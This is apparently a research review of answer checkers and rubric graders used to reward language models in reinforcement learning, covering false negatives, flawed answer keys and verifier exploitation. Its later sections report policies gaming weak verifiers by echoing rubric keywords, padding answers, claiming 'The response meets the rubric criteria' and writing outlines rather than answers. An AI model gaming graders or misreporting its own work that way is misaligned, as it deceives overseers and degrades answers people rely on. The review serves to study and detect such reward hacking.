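A rule-based mathematics checker extracts the final answer, usually from a box, and normalizes it, for example by removing extra spaces. It then compares it with the reference as text, as a number within some tolerance, or by symbolic algebra. A correct answer can be marked wrong because of a failure at any of these steps.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, so any checker that rejected a rewrite was wrong. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. With the Math-Verify library's default settings, 93.0% of the failures involved whitespace or punctuation, such as a period after the answer. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy text handling rather than difficult mathematics.

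The 93.0% figure depends heavily on the design of the test, because half of the rewrites for that checker changed only whitespace or punctuation. The checker rejected 37.2% of those and 37.5% of rewritten sets, but the test included about 25 times as many whitespace and punctuation changes. Xin also notes that real models don't produce the variants at equal rates, so the acceptance figures can't be read as error rates on ordinary answers.

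One of the four checkers also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01%. When the reference was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on real model answers. GPT-4o labeled each answer by whether it agreed with the reference, and its labels closely matched those of two people on 1,000 examples. The table gives false-negative rates in percent on answers from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The first four columns are mathematics datasets, and the last is a collection of questions from science, finance and other fields.

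| Checker | Math | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| verl | 8 | 14 | 11 | 22 | 65 |
| Qwen-Math | 5 | 6 | 6 | 14 | 42 |
| Math-Verify | 5 | 6 | 5 | 12 | 53 |

Huang and colleagues found that verl's checker, which mostly compares strings, marked an average of 14% of correct mathematics answers wrong. They highlight this rate, but the other two checkers they tested averaged 7% to 8%. At least 99% of the mathematics answers that each checker accepted were right.

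In two of their examples, a checker rejected an answer equivalent to the reference. One question asks how many points inside an $n$-sided polygon are intersections of its diagonals. The reference is $C_n^4$, and the checker rejected $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$, which is the same quantity written out. Another question asks for an angle, and the checker rejected 45° because the reference was $\frac{\pi}{4}$. These two answers are equivalent only because the question asks for an angle, so a checker that doesn't use the question can't determine whether they match.

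In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) classified the reasons a rule-based checker had rejected 87,000 correct answers. The most common was natural language in the answer or the reference, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model wrote "odd". Formatting and notation came next. In some of their categories, whether an answer counts as correct depends on how strict the examiner is. For example, one answer is 85.71 where the reference is $\frac{600}{7}$, and a teacher who wanted an exact value would be right to reject it.

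The false-negative rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. Huang and colleagues found that Math-Verify marked more correct answers wrong when they came from stronger models. They suggest this is because stronger models solve harder questions, whose answers are more difficult to check. If so, a rate measured on one model may be too low for a stronger one.

### What model-based checkers recover

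A language model can recognize an equivalent answer without a separate rule for each notation, and the xVerify models do this well on ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues tested them on datasets kept out of their training, with human labels for every answer. The six versions they highlighted were right 95.5% to 96.7% of the time, compared with 96.2% for GPT-4o. Math-Verify was right 55.5% of the time, but it isn't designed for multiple-choice or classification questions. On mathematics alone it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% to 95.7% for xVerify.

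Those averages include many easy cases. Huang and colleagues ran model-based checkers only on mathematics answers that Math-Verify had not accepted. The smallest xVerify model recovered 62% of the correct answers among them, but 21% of the answers it accepted were wrong. A 3-billion-parameter version recovered 78%, and general-verifier, another trained model, recovered 86%. About 10% of the answers that each of these two models accepted were wrong. Using general-verifier as a second check after Math-Verify reduced the false-negative rate on Skywork-OR1 from 12.3% to 2.4%, while the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 2.0%.

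On the 750 hard-to-check responses from Tao and colleagues, general-verifier did worse than the best set of rules. Tao and colleagues also tested AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model that scores a solution without a reference, so theirs is one of the few comparisons of graders with and without a reference on the same ordinary answers. $J$ is the gap between the two acceptance rates.

| Checker | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
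|---|---|---|---|
| verl's basic checker | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| verl's math_verify | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| general-verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The grader without a reference scored better on $J$ than three of the four graders that had one. But it did so by accepting a third of the wrong answers, which a policy might exploit. The rules in verl's math_verify still marked almost a third of the correct answers wrong.

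The survey by Gupta and Joshi also finds that model-based checkers usually err toward accepting answers. It cites a comparison on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while an LLM checker had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. AceMath-7B-RM erred the other way on another test, rejecting 39.2% of correct answers and accepting 2.0% of wrong ones.

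Checkers differ more on difficult items. Gupta and Joshi report that on the hard part of *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for graders that use references, general-purpose models lost about 20 points of accuracy and the best systems lost 8. On a separate benchmark, also called VerifyBench, specialized checkers were more accurate than general models but still tended to reject valid variants.

### Correct answers missing from the reference

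Comparing answers with the reference more accurately doesn't help when the reference omits a correct answer. If an NQ-Open reference list gives only "Peking" as the former name of Beijing, a checker needs outside knowledge to credit "Jicheng", another former name. Huang and colleagues' audit would not count rejecting "Jicheng" as an error, because it used GPT-4o to judge whether answers agreed with the reference.

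Feng and colleagues had people check facts instead. Their annotators found 26 correct answers that reference-based labels had marked incorrect among the EVOUNA answers used to develop their grader, FactForm. LLM judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The low scores are unsurprising, since labels based on the references were already wrong for these answers. The more important finding is that every judge without the facts made the same kind of mistake.

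Feng and colleagues divide a judge's error on an answer into a systematic part, which is the same in every run, and a random part. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random part by $\sqrt{R}$ but leaves the systematic part unchanged. If a correct answer should score 1 but gets 0.3 on average, its expected error is −0.7 whether the judge runs once or a hundred times. Adding different judges reduces this error only if some of them have or can find the information that the reference omits.

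FactForm accepts an answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, it grades the answer using a short note that a language model writes from the question and retrieved Wikipedia passages, without seeing the answer. Feng and colleagues then tested FactForm on new EVOUNA answers. The table gives the average credit, in percent, that graders wrongly withheld from correct answers and wrongly gave to incorrect ones. BEM is a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers.

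| Grader | Withheld from correct answers | Given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1 | 1.0 |
| Containment | 28.4 | 5.8 |
| BEM | 15.3 | 39.5 |
| LLM judge, correct or incorrect | 19.8 | 2.7 |
| LLM judge, five-point scale | 16.1 | 7.1 |
| FactForm | 8.2 | 7.3 |

In their pilot study, where the prompt asked for concise answers, exact match had marked only 42% of correct answers wrong. Most of the EVOUNA systems are chatbots, which tend to answer in sentences, and that probably explains much of the difference.

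FactForm's advantage came from answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect. On answers it marks correct, the judge that chose between correct and incorrect was more accurate than FactForm, so the extra evidence may not be worth obtaining when references are complete. FactForm also lost its advantage when GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the judge. Its average error over correct and incorrect answers was then no lower than that of the other graders.

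False negatives can also lead to bad decisions about when a system should answer. In the pilot, Feng and colleagues used exact-match labels to choose rules for adjusting a model's stated confidence. With the model answering only at a confidence of 0.8 or higher, the chosen rules suppressed 57.4 more correct answers per 100 than the unadjusted confidence did, and only 7.8 more wrong ones. By the human labels, the unadjusted confidence was more accurate overall. On new questions, the effect was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

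### Errors in answer keys

Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect are factually correct, and that about 4% of those it marks correct are not. In a smaller audit of the reference lists for 52 questions from their pilot, they found 38 acceptable, 11 partly wrong and 3 they couldn't resolve. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its reference gave only the end.

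Other reference answers are wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues found a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico whose reference answer was "K'iche", although the correct answer was "Mestizos". Some reference answers go out of date, such as those for questions about the next episode of a television series.

Wrong keys also occur outside trivia. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They also describe *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as false labels. Of these answers, 16.4% were correct but had been marked wrong because references were incomplete or equivalence checks failed.

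These rates aren't directly comparable. The 30% is a share of rejected answers, the 11 in 52 is a share of questions, and SimpleQA's 2.8% includes badly worded questions as well as wrong references. Most of the question sets are also several years old, so the figures may not apply to the newest benchmarks. But as models improve, the same number of wrong answer keys accounts for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. If a model answers 97% of all questions correctly but is marked wrong on 2% of all questions because of bad keys, two-fifths of its recorded errors are actually correct answers.

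### Sampling accepted answers too

*TinyV* audited only rejected answers. A DeepSeek model wrote four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and a rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these, about 87,000, were correct. People checked 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. The count may be too low because it leaves out any correct answer that either model failed to recognize.

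The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract of *TinyV* presents it as a share of all the model's responses. Calculating the false-negative rate also requires the number of correct answers that the checker accepted, and Xu and colleagues didn't audit the accepted answers. The model gave about a million responses and the checker rejected 226,000, so it accepted at most roughly 780,000. If it accepted that many and all of them were correct, the false-negative rate would be about 10%. The rate would be higher if the checker accepted fewer answers or if some of those it accepted were wrong.

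An audit of rejections also can't find false positives. Suppose a grader accepts 700 of 1,000 answers and rejects 300, and an audit finds that 90 of the rejected answers were correct. If all 700 accepted answers are correct, the false-negative rate is 90/790, or 11%, and there are no false positives. If 100 of the accepted answers are wrong, the false-negative rate is 13% and the false-positive rate is 100/310, or 32%. The audit's results are the same in both cases, but $J$ is 0.89 in the first and 0.55 in the second. Moya and colleagues proved that it's impossible to tell from a grader's verdicts alone which accepted answers are wrong.

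A balanced audit therefore samples accepted and rejected answers at random and weights each sampled answer by how many it represents. If auditors check 100 answers of each kind in this example, an accepted answer counts seven times and a rejected one three times. Finding two wrong answers among the 100 accepted ones suggests that about 14 of all accepted answers are wrong, a false-positive rate of about 6%. Such estimates are imprecise when false positives are rare. Even if all 100 accepted answers checked were correct, the false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 9%.

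Feng and colleagues' final test comes close to this design. They labeled all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three LLM judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831, and weighted the results to represent all 998. The annotators saw the question and the answer but not the reference. This matters as much as the sampling, because an auditor who compares answers with an incomplete reference will repeat the grader's mistakes.

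## Training against rubric graders: credit for criteria that were not met

A policy adapts to its verifier during training, which an audit misses if it uses answers that were not adapted to the grader. A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because false positives are usually more dangerous there than false negatives. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) compared two verifiers whose F1 scores were too close to separate, yet one wrongly rejected about 45 more criteria per pass than the other.

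Mahmoud and colleagues measured the effect of wrongly accepted criteria by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, against a weak verifier and, separately, a strong one. Each run used either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, and each prompt had its own rubric. Before training, the weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the evaluation panel on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed on 92% in both fields. The four runs were otherwise identical.

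### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy answer the same 300 test prompts. The verifier and the three panel judges then graded the answers with the same rubrics. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

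Here $w_{i,k}$ is the weight of criterion $k$ for prompt $i$. $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel judges mark it as not met. Each is otherwise 0.

With the bread rubric, a verifier might at first credit a policy's answer only for containing no false statement. At the next checkpoint, the policy writes an answer like answer B, and the verifier also credits the other three criteria. All three panel judges accept the credit for naming yeast (3 points), two reject the credit for explaining the gas (5 points), and all three reject the credit for explaining gluten's role (4 points). The exploitation rate counts only the credit that all three judges reject, so it is 4/12, or 33%. If a majority were enough for rejection, it would be 9/12, or 75%.

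Mahmoud and colleagues describe the newly credited criteria as those the policy has just learned to satisfy. Some were probably credited by chance, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint and may happen to mention something it left out last time. The rate also covers only newly credited criteria, so a rate of 65% late in training doesn't mean that 65% of the policy's total score is undeserved.

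### Weak and strong verifiers

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

A fairly small share of wrong verdicts can produce the high starting rates seen with GPT-4o-mini. Before training, false positives were 10.3% of all its medical verdicts, but roughly 31% of the criteria it credited, assuming about 30% of the criteria were really met. The increase during training is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level.

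The policy improved under the weak verifier, at least for a while. On the medical prompts, its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while its reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. On the science prompts, its reward from the panel rose only from 0.30 to 0.35.

The medical runs showed the same pattern on HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1. The policy with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so its scores measure little of the quality that rubrics leave out, and that quality declined even under the strong verifier.

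Each setting had only one training run, and the published confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini on policies with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. Both started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the medical result is unlikely to be a fluke of one run or a weakness of small policies. The science result was not tested on larger policies in this way.

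### How the verifiers went wrong

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the verifier credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three types. The criteria and answers in the table are invented.

| Failure | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
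|---|---|---|---|
| The answer meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Says that yeast produces carbon dioxide and that gluten traps it | "Yeast fills the dough with carbon dioxide." |
| The verifier infers content that the answer doesn't state | 34.6% | States that yeast ferments more slowly in the cold | "Leave the dough somewhere warm to rise." |
| The verifier matches at the wrong level of precision | 29.4% | Says that gluten traps the gas | "Gluten is an important part of bread dough." |

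The last example is keyword matching in the strict sense, because the answer is on the criterion's topic and uses its main term but doesn't make its claim. Mahmoud and colleagues call this topical alignment, and it accounts for 21.1% of all cases. In the other 8.3% in that row, the answer substitutes a related idea, such as saying that starch traps the gas.

Keyword echo may also trigger some of the inferences. In 17.9% of cases, the verifier inferred the required claim from context, much as GPT-4 credited students with diagnoses that it had inferred from the symptoms they listed. If a bare term prompted all of these inferences, keyword matching would account for 39% of the cases, but nobody checked which words prompted them. In most of the remaining cases, the answer supplies some of the required substance and gets credit for all of it.

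The first two types overlap. Another 16.6% of cases count as inferred content because the answer makes the main claim but leaves out a required reason or qualification. However, a criterion that asks for a recommendation and the reason for it is also a compound criterion. If these cases moved to the first row, partly met criteria would make up more than half of the total. The verifier gave credit for partly met criteria even though it was instructed to return false if any part of a criterion was missing.

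GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both verifiers, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the errors reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics. The rubrics could be part of the reason, since both verifiers applied the same compound criteria. The same two models also described and sorted every failure, which could make the mixes look more alike than they were.

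The stable mix suggests that the policy didn't come to rely on a single trick. Its medical answers became 4.1 times as long with GPT-4o-mini and 2.8 times as long with GPT-OSS-120B. Longer answers mention more topics, which gives a verifier more chances to accept a partial or approximate match.

### A warning sign that needs no panel

Running three frontier models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy and the rubric. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers per prompt. They then calculate how probable the policy finds those answers without the rubric and with it. The gap is the difference between the two average log-probabilities per token:

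$$\Delta = \ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}$$

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy already tends to write what it would if it could see the rubric.

Within each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak verifier, the gap and the panel's reward both peaked partway through training, while the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end. Stopping at the gap's peak would have been only slightly better than stopping at the verifier's. Across the three policy sizes, the panel's reward would have been at most 0.13% below its best at the gap's peak, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below at the verifier's.

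The gap also can't identify which credits were undeserved, because the impossibility results of Moya and colleagues apply to it. It is useful only while the correlation holds, and the evidence for that so far comes from one family of policies.

### Planting a bias to see whether the policy finds it

In ordinary training it is hard to tell which of a judge's many biases a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues addressed this by adding one known bias to the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored each answer against the rubric, and a second copy added 0.5 to the score if it found a planted feature. The researchers call this environment CHERRL and treat the rubric score without the bonus as the measure of quality. In a check of 24 training steps, this score differed from scores given by two of the researchers by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

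The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks. The planted biases favored particular words, polite or reassuring phrases, self-praise, or a fixed format. The researchers considered hacking to have started once the biased reward had diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature had become common among top-scoring answers. This happened in six of the eight combinations of dataset and bias.

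| Training data | Planted preference | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Closing phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | "Empower" and related words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part structure | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

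The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones had it, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio 2.25. Within each dataset, features with higher ratios were discovered earlier. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such features along with the good answers that contain them. The conditional advantage plays the same role in the theory of Egashira and colleagues.

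Six runs are too few to establish this firmly. The ratio for the three-part structure was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. How often a feature appears may matter as much. Wang, Hao and colleagues think rarity explains the two combinations that were never hacked: polite phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench.

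Once the policy had found a bias, how fast the bias spread seemed to depend on how easy the feature was to write. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the favored words every time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the three-part structure only 66% of the time. That structure was the only one of the six features to spread slowly. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 barely affected how fast a bias spread, but the policy found the bias sooner when the bonus was larger. The "feel free" bias took hold at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5, and at step 70 with 1.0.

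Policies that learned to exploit a planted bias scored lower on benchmarks than policies trained without one. On IFBench, an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7 and a policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3. The three policies that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the policy that learned self-praise fell from 42.8 to 36.1. The policies that learned favored words and polite closings improved slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2, but the policy trained without a bias reached 47.4.

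None of these biases rewarded using the rubric's own terms, and a bonus worth half the scale is probably larger than most accidental biases in a judge. Still, the results give some reason to expect that policies will start echoing rubric keywords early in training and soon do it often. These terms are common in good answers and easy for a language model to produce.

The planted tricks were also easy to recognize in the text. An LLM agent detected all six by comparing answers from different stages of training, without seeing the hidden rubric score, and dated four to within seven steps. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from each step separately, missed three. The partial matches that Mahmoud and colleagues found would probably be harder to spot, since they leave no repeated phrase.

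### Answers that claim to satisfy the rubric

Self-praise also appears when nobody deliberately rewards it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a policy for training on rubric rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy imitated complete answers from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric and was told to maximize the score. In on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both policies then trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the verifier.

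After 600 steps, 75.2% of the fine-tuned policy's answers contained phrases that referred to the rubric or vouched for the answer's own correctness, structure or length, compared with 1.7% of the distilled policy's answers. In one example, the task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. The fine-tuned policy described the derivation without giving it and wrote, "The response meets the rubric criteria." It also claimed to have written at least 7,000 words, which would hardly have fit within the verifier's 8,192-token limit on its total input. The verifier gave this answer full marks and gave 0.648 to the distilled policy's answer, which contained actual formulas.

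By that point, all eight answers received full credit in 41.2% of prompt groups, so the rubric score could not separate good answers from bad ones in those groups and gave the policy nothing to learn from. When Qwen3-32B regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to accept such claims as evidence, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. The flagged answers lost an average of 0.57 each.

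The researchers regraded only flagged answers, which made up 1.7% of the distilled policy's answers, so its average could hardly have changed. The small drop, from 0.894 to 0.889, therefore doesn't show that its answers would score well under stricter grading. GPT-4o-mini provided a fairer check by applying similar instructions to every answer in a held-out test. The distilled policies scored 0.735 and 0.829 at two model sizes, compared with 0.682 and 0.815 for the fine-tuned ones. These gaps are much smaller than the one at step 600, possibly because the test used checkpoints with less hacking.

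Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance, which the policy copied and reinforcement learning then amplified. This would fit the CHERRL results, where a policy that had not first been trained on such answers took more than 450 steps to start using self-praise.

In a separate run, the researchers asked the teacher for a complete answer without telling it to maximize the score. The policy then learned a different trick, writing instructions for an answer instead of the answer itself. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote lines such as "Discuss the performance implications of defragmentation on SSDs and the benefits of wear leveling," and the verifier awarded 30 out of 30. This is almost purely keyword echo, because the answer names the topics in the rubric and explains none of them. By step 896, a simple rule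 flagged 42.6% of the policy's answers as such outlines, though the rule could also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found a similar case with a different kind of verifier, which uses a rubric to compare two answers. The policy trained against it learned to claim that its answers complied, while its accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark whose instructions a program can check, fell below the untrained policy's. The verifier had been the most accurate of its kind at predicting which of two answers people prefer, so predicting preferences well doesn't make a verifier safe to train against.

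### Graders that make the same mistakes

All the figures from Mahmoud and colleagues depend on the panel. Its three models come from different companies, but that doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLM judges labeled 1,000 items in a classification task without rubrics. The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is then

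$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

which gives 2.18 for the nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes. The correlation for Mahmoud and colleagues' panel is unknown.

Rubric graders share errors too, even when their designs differ. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM judges with two models that return only a probability for each permitted verdict. Every grader applied the same criteria to answers that people had already graded. On criteria with several levels, such as ratings from 1 to 5, the LLM judges repeated 96.0% of the most confident errors made by one probability model, Jev, and 86.5% of those made by the other, Perplexity's Decider. If the errors had been independent,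 the expected figures would have been 50.3% and 47.9%.

Looking only at Jev's confident errors probably overstates how much its errors overlap with those of the LLM judges. Across all of Jev's errors, the LLM judges repeated them 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the dataset. Some of these may not be errors, because most of Jev's confident errors were on answers that the human raters disagreed about. But combining the graders' verdicts was never significantly more accurate than using the best single grader, and more expensive LLM judges mostly repeated the same errors.

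Shared errors could bias the exploitation rate in either direction. On six of the seven datasets with several levels, Jev and the three LLM judges all gave lower ratings on average than people did. If the panel is too strict in the same way, some of the credits it rejects were deserved, and the measured exploitation rate is too high.

The measured exploitation rate can also be too low, because answers that fool the verifier may fool the panel's judges too. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a Gemma policy on school mathematics with a judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. In the first of five runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. A judge from another model family, not used in training, accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training and 62% after. These runs also show that holistic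 judges can be exploited, though they don't show whether a rubric would have helped. In two of the five runs the training judge's acceptance rate fell slightly, so results from any single run call for caution.

Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts. Each panel judge scored between 79 and 82 on macro-F1, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong verifier, scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. Measured against the experts, the strong verifier was about as accurate as the judges checking it. Some of the 15% to 28% exploitation under the strong verifier may therefore be panel error, because the panel isn't clearly right when it rejects a criterion that the verifier credited.

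The rise under GPT-4o-mini is harder to explain that way, since a panel that was equally strict throughout would not by itself produce an increase of 26 points. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a lower bound because they count only unanimous rejections. That holds if those rejections are nearly always right, but the experts' verdicts don't establish this for the trained policy's answers, because the experts graded answers by GPT-4 models that had not trained against either verifier. Experts could show how far the rates are off, and in which direction, by grading a sample of the credits that the panel rejected and some that it accepted.

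## Training against incomplete rubrics: criteria met while quality falls

A verifier that applied every criterion correctly could teach a policy to write worse answers if the rubric left out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues checked for this in the medical policy they had trained with their strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. The three panel judges compared its answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts, both with and without the rubrics. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

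The verdicts also conflicted on individual prompts. On 304 of the 432 prompts without ties (70%), most judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while most judges without it preferred the untrained model. The judges without the rubric also rated every answer on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
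| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The decline was smaller in science, where the policy trained with the strong verifier won 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons and its overall rating fell by 0.31. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the overall rating fell by 2.26 in medicine and 1.65 in science, so better verification reduced the decline but didn't prevent it.

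In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical prompts with a different verifier and got a more lopsided result. GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained policy's answers only 3.1% of the time in medicine and 38.6% in science. The average length of the medical answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

### What the rubrics reward

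Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics reward content too much and penalize errors too little. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. About half the total weight was on specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy.

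During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these disclaimers to almost any medical answer, whether or not they help the patient.

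The bread rubric shows how this can happen with perfect grading. A short, accurate answer that explains the gas but leaves out gluten scores 11/15. A long answer that covers everything but makes one false statement scores 12/15. It would score the same with ten false statements, because a yes-or-no criterion deducts a fixed amount however many there are.

The medical answers fit this account. They grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the policy satisfied more presence-based criteria on a prompt, it also tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the criteria satisfied, so the extra errors seem to have come from making more claims rather than from a higher error rate.

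Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational, and the balance of weights is probably not the whole explanation. Scores fell by only 2.0 points on absence-based criteria and rose by 14.9 on the others, so the trained policy's answers would still have outscored the untrained model's unless absence-based criteria had carried more than 88% of the weight. Training with different weights might have changed how the policy wrote, but increasing the weights of absence-based criteria barely helped when Ryu and colleagues tried it. The resulting policy won 8.5% of comparisons with the untrained model on the medical prompts, up from 3.1%, and 6.3% on HealthBench prompts, down from 7.1%. This is probably because the existing absence-based criteria don't describe most of the policy's errors. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it might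 go wrong.

On HealthBench prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues' policy lost only 0.24 points of overall quality. They note that the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, where absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so their balance can't explain why the judges found a smaller loss. A better explanation seems to be that the policy's answers grew only 1.7-fold on these prompts, compared with 2.8-fold on the other medical prompts.

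### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the fall in quality to combining rubric scores in a weighted sum, which lets points for easy criteria make up for missing the most important one. A reminder to stay hydrated may earn as much as the correct decision to send a patient to the emergency room, and it is much easier to write.

When Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics and tested on HealthBench, its score on the criteria written for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria from practicing physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long answer.

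The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount. This is good evidence that echoing keywords can raise the reward under a medical rubric if the keywords are specific enough.

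One experiment tested the effect of adding up the scores for individual criteria. It kept the wording of the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. The score on the physicians' criteria was 26.0 with addition and 34.9 when the criteria in a group counted only if the answer met all of them. It was 36.7 when the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. Limiting answer length made the answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1. All of these policies still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. Addition therefore seems to account for roughly a third of the loss in medicine, and verbosity alone for very little.

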